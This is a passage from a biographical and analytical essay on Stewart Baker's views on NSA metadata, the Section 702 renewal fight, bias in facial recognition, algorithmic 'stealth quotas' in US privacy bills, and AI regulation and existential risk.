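Bracy notes that both sides of the surveillance debate used the quotation. Critics treated it as an admission by a former NSA lawyer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert and privacy advocate, quoted it in 2015 while arguing that the difference between metadata and content was "largely illusionary". Defenders took it as a statement of the records' value. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called it "absolutely correct" when an opponent read it out in a 2014 debate, and added, "We kill people based on metadata." Both readings are sound, because call records reveal so much about people that they help investigators and also intrude on everyone else.

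Baker and Lawfare disagreed over naming the intelligence official whose 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Baker later wrote an article for Lawfare that named the person he believed had made the complaint, but the editor, Benjamin Wittes, would not print the name. In the tribute by Antón and colleagues, Wittes recalls that they settled the matter on the phone, laughing. Baker used the name, Wittes redacted it, and Baker denounced the redaction in the article itself.

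Baker wrote there that the whistleblower's identity was not classified, that the law barred only government employees from revealing it, and that the whistleblower was in no more danger than the officials who had testified in public. He called the omission "security theater". But an editor can reasonably decline to print what the law allows. Baker's comparison with the public witnesses also overlooks that the whistleblower had used a confidential channel, and that exposing one person who does so may discourage others. Baker gave Lawfare credit for publishing his protest, which he thought some social media platforms would have deleted. Wittes still stood by the decision after Baker's death.

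Wittes told the story with affection, but he also wrote that Baker could be bullheaded, that his politics were "sometimes wackily conservative", and that his contrarianism "sometimes took him to places he shouldn't have gone". Paul Rosenzweig, who had also worked in the DHS policy office, said that Baker would occasionally say something outrageous "just to watch people's heads explode", though he thought Baker usually meant to expose a weak assumption. Herb Lin, who opposed Baker on encryption, compared Baker's bureaucratic skill to a martial art, with small moves applied at the right pressure points.

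Peter Swire, a Democrat who served on President Obama's surveillance review group, debated Baker on privacy and invited him to his wedding. After one debate, Baker advised Swire's wife, Annie Antón, a Republican, to tell her husband the wrong date for the election. Weaver said he would most miss the conversations in which he and Baker disagreed. These people all liked Baker and wrote within days of his death, so their accounts are better evidence of how he treated opponents than of whether he was right. None of the nine contributors spoke for the privacy groups he had blamed in *Skating on Stilts*.

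### The fight over Section 702

Baker's last campaign was for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It was due to expire in April 2026. On 28 January he urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to renew it, saying it contributed to 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefings.

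The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI receives the communications of about 3 per cent of the targets, those under full national security investigation, and its agents can search them for an American's name or phone number. Most of the controversy concerns these searches, called queries, and many critics want agents to get a warrant first. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a longtime critic of the programme, pointed out at the same hearing that the government needs no individual court order to collect the material in the first place (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026).

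In *Testimony of Stewart Baker on Renewal of Section 702 of FISA*, Baker (2026) conceded that FBI agents had broken the query rules for years, in hundreds of thousands of searches. He blamed the rules at least as much as the agents. Before searching, an agent needed a specific reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In effect, agents could check whether an American was in touch with a target only if they already had grounds to think so. Police can search most other databases without suspecting anything, for example to check whether a driver has a licence. The FBI's search forms had also included Section 702 data unless an agent opted out.

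He also conceded that some queries, about Black Lives Matter activists and suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, suggested an improper motive. But he said nobody had shown that an agent acted out of malice, and he thought the affair looked increasingly like "a scandal without a victim". In a footnote he acknowledged that a federal privacy board had found two improperly motivated queries, both involving family members.

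Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, asked Baker in writing whether he was excusing politically motivated searches of people he considered guilty. In *Answers to Written Questions from Members of the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Baker (2026) rejected this "obnoxious notion" and said that any further evidence of malice would have emerged by now. He had put the point better in a revised version of his testimony, *It's Time to Renew Section 702 of FISA Permanently* (2026), where he noted that Trump's appointees had spent more than a year declassifying files about surveillance under earlier administrations and had found no case in which the Biden administration used Section 702 to harm Trump or his supporters. That is fairly good evidence about the January 6 queries but weaker evidence about the Black Lives Matter activists, because the appointees had much less reason to investigate on the activists'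 behalf.

Baker was more worried that agents had become afraid to search at all. FBI queries about Americans fell from 2,964,643 in 2020–21 to 5,518 in 2023–24, as the bureau tightened its rules and began to penalise violations. Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the department's inspector general that agents were not running queries they should have run. To Baker, this looked like the summer of 2001, when agents who valued their careers stayed away from the wall. But the bureau had also stopped searching the Section 702 data by default, so much of the drop may have been in queries that agents had never deliberately chosen to run. When Senator Chris Coons pressed him, Baker agreed that the evidence of deterrence was "not conclusive".

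Baker's main argument against a warrant was that the government already held the data lawfully. He compared a query to pressing Ctrl-F in a long document, and said that investigators don't need a warrant to open their own filing cabinet. He argued that the law protects a conversation when the government collects it, not each time an official looks at it again. Lee objected that agents were searching private messages gathered while the government was pursuing somebody else. Baker replied that investigators already search the files of unrelated criminal cases for a suspect's name. That reply is only partly convincing, because a judge approves each wiretap in a criminal case, while under Section 702 the court approves general procedures and never rules on individual targets.

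Baker also doubted that a warrant would prevent abuse. In 2016 and 2017 four judges of the foreign intelligence court had approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, under a different part of the act. Baker thought the evidence was weak from the start and "downright laughable" by the end. In Chicago in 1994 he had attributed the same court's record of approving every application to the caution of government lawyers. Now he called its review of the Page case "lackadaisical". He put more trust in written justifications, supervisors and audits, much as he had in 2003. The Page case shows that judges can fail, but that is as much a reason to add those checks to a warrant requirement as to do without one.

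He did offer a compromise, a "staircase" of queries. An agent would first learn only whether the database held anything about a person, then see the metadata and finally the content, meeting a stricter test at each step. Metadata needed lighter safeguards, he wrote, because searching it had "fewer privacy implications". This fits awkwardly with his 2013 remark, but the two can be reconciled because a Section 702 query shows one person's contacts with foreign targets, while the bulk phone records could show nearly everybody's contacts with each other. Baker also wanted to use the simplest query more widely to vet people entering the country, which would have extended the screening he had built at DHS.

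Above all, Baker wanted Congress to make Section 702 permanent. He thought a divided Congress would eventually miss a renewal deadline, and he compared the repeated short extensions to "picking up nickels in front of a steamroller". He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that "if I had any hair, it would already be on fire" because the intelligence agencies had been so slow to lobby for renewal.

On 30 April, the day Baker died, Congress extended FISA Section 702 by six weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June. The lapse, which Baker had predicted, did not stop the collection, because the court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the agencies could keep operating under that approval until it expired. In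 November, senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner pushed for renewal before the new Congress met, over the objections of privacy advocates quoted in Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering whether to restore the law and whether to require a warrant.

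## How Baker came to write about AI, and what he argued

Baker came to artificial intelligence through facial recognition. In *Stealth Quotas*, an October 2022 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he recalled that he had begun by studying claims that the technology was "rife with race and gender bias". He concluded that most were outdated, false or incomplete. His work on border screening at DHS had given him a reason to care, because a camera that compared faces with passport photos could take over part of the officers' job.

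### The facial recognition article

In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022), Baker accepted that the technology had once worked worse for some groups. He cited a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems correctly matched about 94.5% of photos of men, of white people and of the middle-aged, but 91.7% for the young, 89.5% for women and 88.7% for Black people. Baker blamed two technical faults. Developers had trained their systems on too few minority faces, and poor lighting and exposure had spoiled photos of darker skin. He argued that more data and better cameras would fix both.

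He thought they largely had. In 2018 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems for the US government, found error rates below 0.2% under good conditions. Baker also turned to two agencies he knew from his time at DHS, Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration. At the border, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in a 2017 pilot to 0.2% in 2019, lower than the rate for men. Customs and Border Protection did not record travellers' race, so it used citizenship as a stand-in and found a "negligible" effect. Citizenship is a crude substitute because it cannot reveal a difference between Black and white Americans.

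Baker also argued that the remaining errors did little harm. At an airport, the usual problem for an honest traveller is a false non-match, in which the system fails to match two photos of the same person. An officer then looks at the passport and asks a few questions. Baker compared this to a drug that works slightly better in men than in women, where doctors adjust the dose and nobody calls the drug sexist. A false match, in which the system identifies two different people as the same person, could lead to a wrongful arrest. He said this had happened very rarely and that police could prevent it by comparing the faces themselves.

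He wrote that a "moral panic" had led at least five states to ban or restrict their agencies' use of the technology. IBM had abandoned its research, Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales to the police, and Chinese and Russian companies dominated NIST's rankings.

### The evidence on false matches

The 2012 figures show how often a system recognised the right person, but not how often it made a false match. NIST published a large study of both missed and false matches in December 2019, two years before Baker's article. He cited other NIST tests but left out this study's findings on false matches.

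The study covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photos. When the algorithms compared one photo with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When they searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher false match rates. Joy Buolamwini, who researches bias in facial analysis, called the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that the problem was over, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and in the mugshot searches the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Those results support Baker's belief that engineers could reduce the disparities.

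Better lighting will not eliminate false matches, however. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they arise mainly because two faces are alike, and occur even in pristine images, while false non-matches depend heavily on photo quality. False match rates also vary more between groups. In 2022 Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the worst-affected group's false non-match rate was almost always less than twice the average across groups, while the worst false match rate ranged from about 6 to more than 300 times the average. Baker was mostly right about false non-matches, which inconvenience travellers, but he had little evidence about false matches, which can make an innocent person a suspect.

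Later data have not settled the question. Slides by Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, show "broad durable gains" against false non-matches up to 2026, but include a warning about agencies that keep using old algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of one algorithm whose false match rate in database searches is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and another whose rate for every group is at most three times that for European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as European women, which created more chances of a false match. This does not explain a 19-fold gap for West African women, because the database held fewer of them than of European women.

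A large ratio between two tiny rates may not matter much. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. But police search large databases. Nicholas Weaver, a regular on Baker's podcast, made this point in a 2021 debate with him, The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias*. A 1% error rate is harmless when comparing two photos, but across ten million photos it would produce 100,000 false matches. (Weaver, doing the sum aloud, said 10,000.)

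Baker assumed that facial recognition software would filter out weak matches, because it reports a match only when the probability is high, "often a 95 percent probability". NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer chooses its own scale. NIST also describes police searches with no minimum score, in which the software ranks the most similar faces and a person judges them.

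That makes Baker's main safeguard, the human check, more important but less reliable. He and Weaver agreed in 2021 that an officer should confirm any match before an arrest. But the software has already chosen the face for its resemblance to the suspect, so a second look is not an independent test. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, for stealing watches after a search matched his old driving licence photo to shop video. A security contractor who had seen only the video had picked him from a photo line-up. In 2023 the same force arrested an innocent woman, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her from a line-up that followed a facial recognition search.

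Three such arrests, all of Black men, had come to light when Baker wrote, so "very few" was a fair description of the known cases. By early 2025, at least eight were known. The true number is uncertain because police do not always disclose that they used the software. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up based only on such a result. These rules are stricter than the eyesight check Baker had proposed, but they fit his broader view that procedures can control the risk.

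False matches also matter at the border. Baker remarked that they don't hurt honest travellers there and, if anything, help identity thieves. This was a strangely relaxed way to treat a security failure, given that he had spent years trying to keep impostors out.

### The stealth quotas argument

In *Stealth Quotas*, Baker extended his argument from facial recognition to every algorithm that helps allocate jobs, loans or university places. He focused on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan privacy bill, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Biden White House had just published. Both called for organisations to look for and mitigate unequal effects on protected groups.

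Baker first argued that these texts treated a disparity as a harm in itself, whether it came from recent discrimination, from history or from people's own choices. He then argued that designers cannot tell why a machine-learning model makes its predictions, so they cannot find and remove only the illegitimate part of a disparity. They can instead retrain the model, either by feeding it invented data from a world in which all groups fare equally or by penalising accurate predictions that have the wrong demographic mix. The model then learns to pick the best candidates within each group while keeping to the desired proportions.

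The last step explains the word "stealth". The software company does the retraining before it sells the product, and tells the buyer only that the product is free of bias. The buyer has little reason to ask more because, in Baker's view, most large institutions care more about avoiding discrimination charges than about choosing the best people. A rejected applicant learns only that "the computer" judged him unsuitable. Baker thought a lawsuit by the applicant would fail because the ADPPA exempted measures to prevent unlawful discrimination or to diversify a pool of applicants.

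Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for 100 places, and a score selects 90 from A and 10 from B. The success rates are 11.25% and 5%. Exact proportion would require 80 and 20, so ten applicants from A would lose places they had won on the score. Baker feared this result. But under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for hiring, B's success rate need only reach 80% of A's. A split of 83 and 17 meets the guideline, with rates of 10.4% and 8.5%, and displaces seven people. The guideline is not legally a quota, because an employer who falls short of it can still defend the score.

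Baker's argument was stronger when he said that people mean incompatible things by fairness. In the 2021 debate he discussed COMPAS, a program used in Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Baker answered that its predictions were about equally accurate for both races, and that achieving one kind of fairness would destroy the other.

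The arithmetic supports him whenever reoffending rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, as will 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group do reoffend. Among people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20 of 50 in the first group, or 40%, but only 8 of 80 in the second, or 10%.

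Without disputing the mathematics, Weaver objected that the data came from biased policing and that a simpler model based on criminal history gave better results than COMPAS. Baker agreed, adding that with age included "you don't need the AI at all". This concession damages his claim that reducing bias normally makes a model less accurate. So does his article on facial recognition, in which more data both improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps. The trade-off he described is real when a model is already as accurate as it can be and the groups still differ, but a regulator cannot assume that every model has reached that point.

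Weaver also raised the problem of proxies. Even if a lender deletes race from its data, a model may reconstruct much of it from postcodes and names. Baker replied that American law had never banned everything that correlates with race, and that a general ban would amount to quotas. He wanted companies to disclose every adjustment they made for fairness. Weaver wanted them to explain their decisions and let others examine their training data, and Baker acknowledged that such rules might be necessary.

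### Disparate impact and its legal defence

Baker's reading of the bills depended on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice may be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were doing well, and the requirements kept out many Black workers.

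Baker described disparate impact as any outcome in which a group's benefits fall short of its share of the population. His definition is broader than the legal doctrine, under which courts generally measure a group's share against the people qualified for the job. An employer can also keep a test that is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, unless a challenger shows that a less harmful alternative would have served. Since 1991 federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race.

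Baker acknowledged the defence in a 2024 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, but thought it almost worthless. He quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who had offered to donate $10,000 to charity if anyone could identify a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact on any group, and nobody had claimed the money. If every test is suspect and the defence is uncertain, a cautious employer may hire to balance the numbers across groups, a temptation the Supreme Court warned of in 1989. This concern about incentives is serious, but Heriot's challenge shows how common disparities are, not how many of them employers could justify.

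Civil rights groups such as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported the anti-discrimination provisions in the ADPPA. They argued mainly that software can shut people out of housing, credit or work without anyone intending it, and that the victims rarely see the data or the code. A law that required proof of intent would be of almost no use to them. Baker and these groups both described applicants who cannot find out why a machine rejected them, but they had different applicants in mind.

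### Three drafts of a privacy bill

A House committee approved the ADPPA 53 to 2 in 2022, but the bill went no further. In 2024, the Republican chair of that committee and the Democratic chair of its Senate counterpart backed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA).

In his first post on the new bill, Baker attacked section 13, which required organisations to evaluate their algorithms "to reduce the risk of" harms that included disparate impact. The section covered almost any computer process that used personal data to help make a decision, even a spreadsheet. He saw no business necessity defence in it. He wrote that a pool that ranked would-be lifeguards by a swimming test would have to adjust the scores until minorities did as well as everyone else. He also predicted that Harvard would use the bill to restore the racial preferences the Supreme Court had struck down in 2023.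 Section 14 let people opt out of an algorithm's judgment, but Baker expected Harvard's staff to suspect an applicant who did so of racism.

Baker claimed more than the words he quoted support. A duty to reduce a risk is weaker than a duty to eliminate a disparity, and an organisation might meet the weaker duty by dropping a useless criterion or correcting bad data. His stronger argument was that a company that must report on its disparities has an incentive to make them disappear by the cheapest method.

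Within two weeks, a second draft had removed the disparate-impact language. In *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker credited publicity for the change, though he noted that the drafters had given no explanation. He still objected to a duty to assess harm to a "group of individuals", and proposed an amendment to bar developers from using race, sex or similar traits to change an algorithm's results, except to remedy proven discrimination that had distorted its data. Even then, developers would have had to ensure that people disadvantaged by the change could be identified, notified and allowed to object.

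Baker called this "a very rough cut". Read literally, it would have stopped a company from adding more Black faces to a training set to improve recognition of Black people, a remedy he recommended in the same post. It might also have forbidden a developer to instruct a chatbot not to discriminate by race, since it covered prompting as well as training.

The third draft, in June, dropped all the provisions on algorithmic discrimination and civil rights. In *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker declared "a complete victory" and wrote that committee members and staff had undoubtedly been reading his posts and changing the bill in response. He did not know which ones, and promised to buy them a beer if he found out. The timing fits his account but does not prove it. The bill's Republican sponsor had another reason to cut provisions that conservatives disliked, because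 the bill faced what Baker himself expected to be a fierce fight among Republicans.

Civil rights groups turned against the bill because of the cuts, and House Republican leaders still opposed it. The committee cancelled its session on 27 June 2024 shortly before it was due to begin, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

Baker had meanwhile begun criticising a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, passed in May 2024, which he expected courts to read as covering disparate impact. The state later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Federal policy moved closer to Baker's position in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In an order that same month, Trump objected that Colorado's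 law might force AI models to produce false results, which was close to Baker's own objection. Disparate impact remains part of federal employment law, however, because Congress put it in the statute in 1991.

### AI regulation and existential risk

In his podcast notes from 2023 and 2024, Baker opposed most proposals for regulating AI but did not dismiss the fear that it could threaten humanity. In *What Makes AI Safe?* (2023), he called the idea of AI safety opaque, and toxic because of what he saw as ideological purges by technology companies' "trust and safety" departments. Yet he had "no doubt that a potential existential issue lurks" beneath the most ambitious projects. A month later, in *How Worried Should We Be About “Existential” AI Risk?* (2023), he disagreed with his guest Mark MacCarthy, who had called such risks a fantasy, but remained "deeply skeptical" of other AI regulation,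 especially rules against bias.

In June 2023 MacCarthy argued that talk of extinction distracted from problems with copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. Baker was "utterly flummoxed" that people on the left would not discuss both extinction and these problems, according to Lawfare's *Debating AI Regulation*. He doubted that the problems MacCarthy listed needed new laws, because copyright owners were already suing, the Federal Trade Commission could already pursue fraud and monopoly, and harms to privacy were still speculative.

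He was similarly impatient with governments' plans. Lawfare's *The International Regulatory Dogpile* records his complaint that they had "dusted off their old prejudices". He said Europe was obsessed with data protection and the Biden administration wanted only to talk. He doubted that the EU's AI Act would shape the industry elsewhere, since companies could build products for the rest of the world and add European restrictions later. When four federal agencies announced in 2023 that existing law let them pursue biased AI, he found their legal claim plausible but suspected what the notes of The Cyberlaw Podcast (2023) call "a surreptitious introduction of quotas". But he admired Japan's decision to let companies train models on copyrighted work, which he thought would draw the industry there.

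Baker did not oppose all restraint, however. He found the investor Marc Andreessen's essay against AI regulation persuasive until its end, where Andreessen proposed using AI to stop people who misused it. "Sorry, Mark, it doesn't work that way," Baker wrote. He added that nobody was using more encryption to stop the crimes that encryption made possible, returning to the argument he had made for the Clipper Chip.

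His concern about catastrophe varied. In October 2023 he and the law professor Scott Shapiro wondered how dangerous AI could be when the most advanced systems got multiplication right only 85% of the time. Accuracy at multiplication was a poor guide to what later systems would do. By spring 2024 he was recommending the Gladstone Report, a study of catastrophic AI risks written for the State Department, as an antidote to complacency in *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He found the report's account of the dangers more persuasive than its plan to avert them through regulation, but offered no plan of his own.
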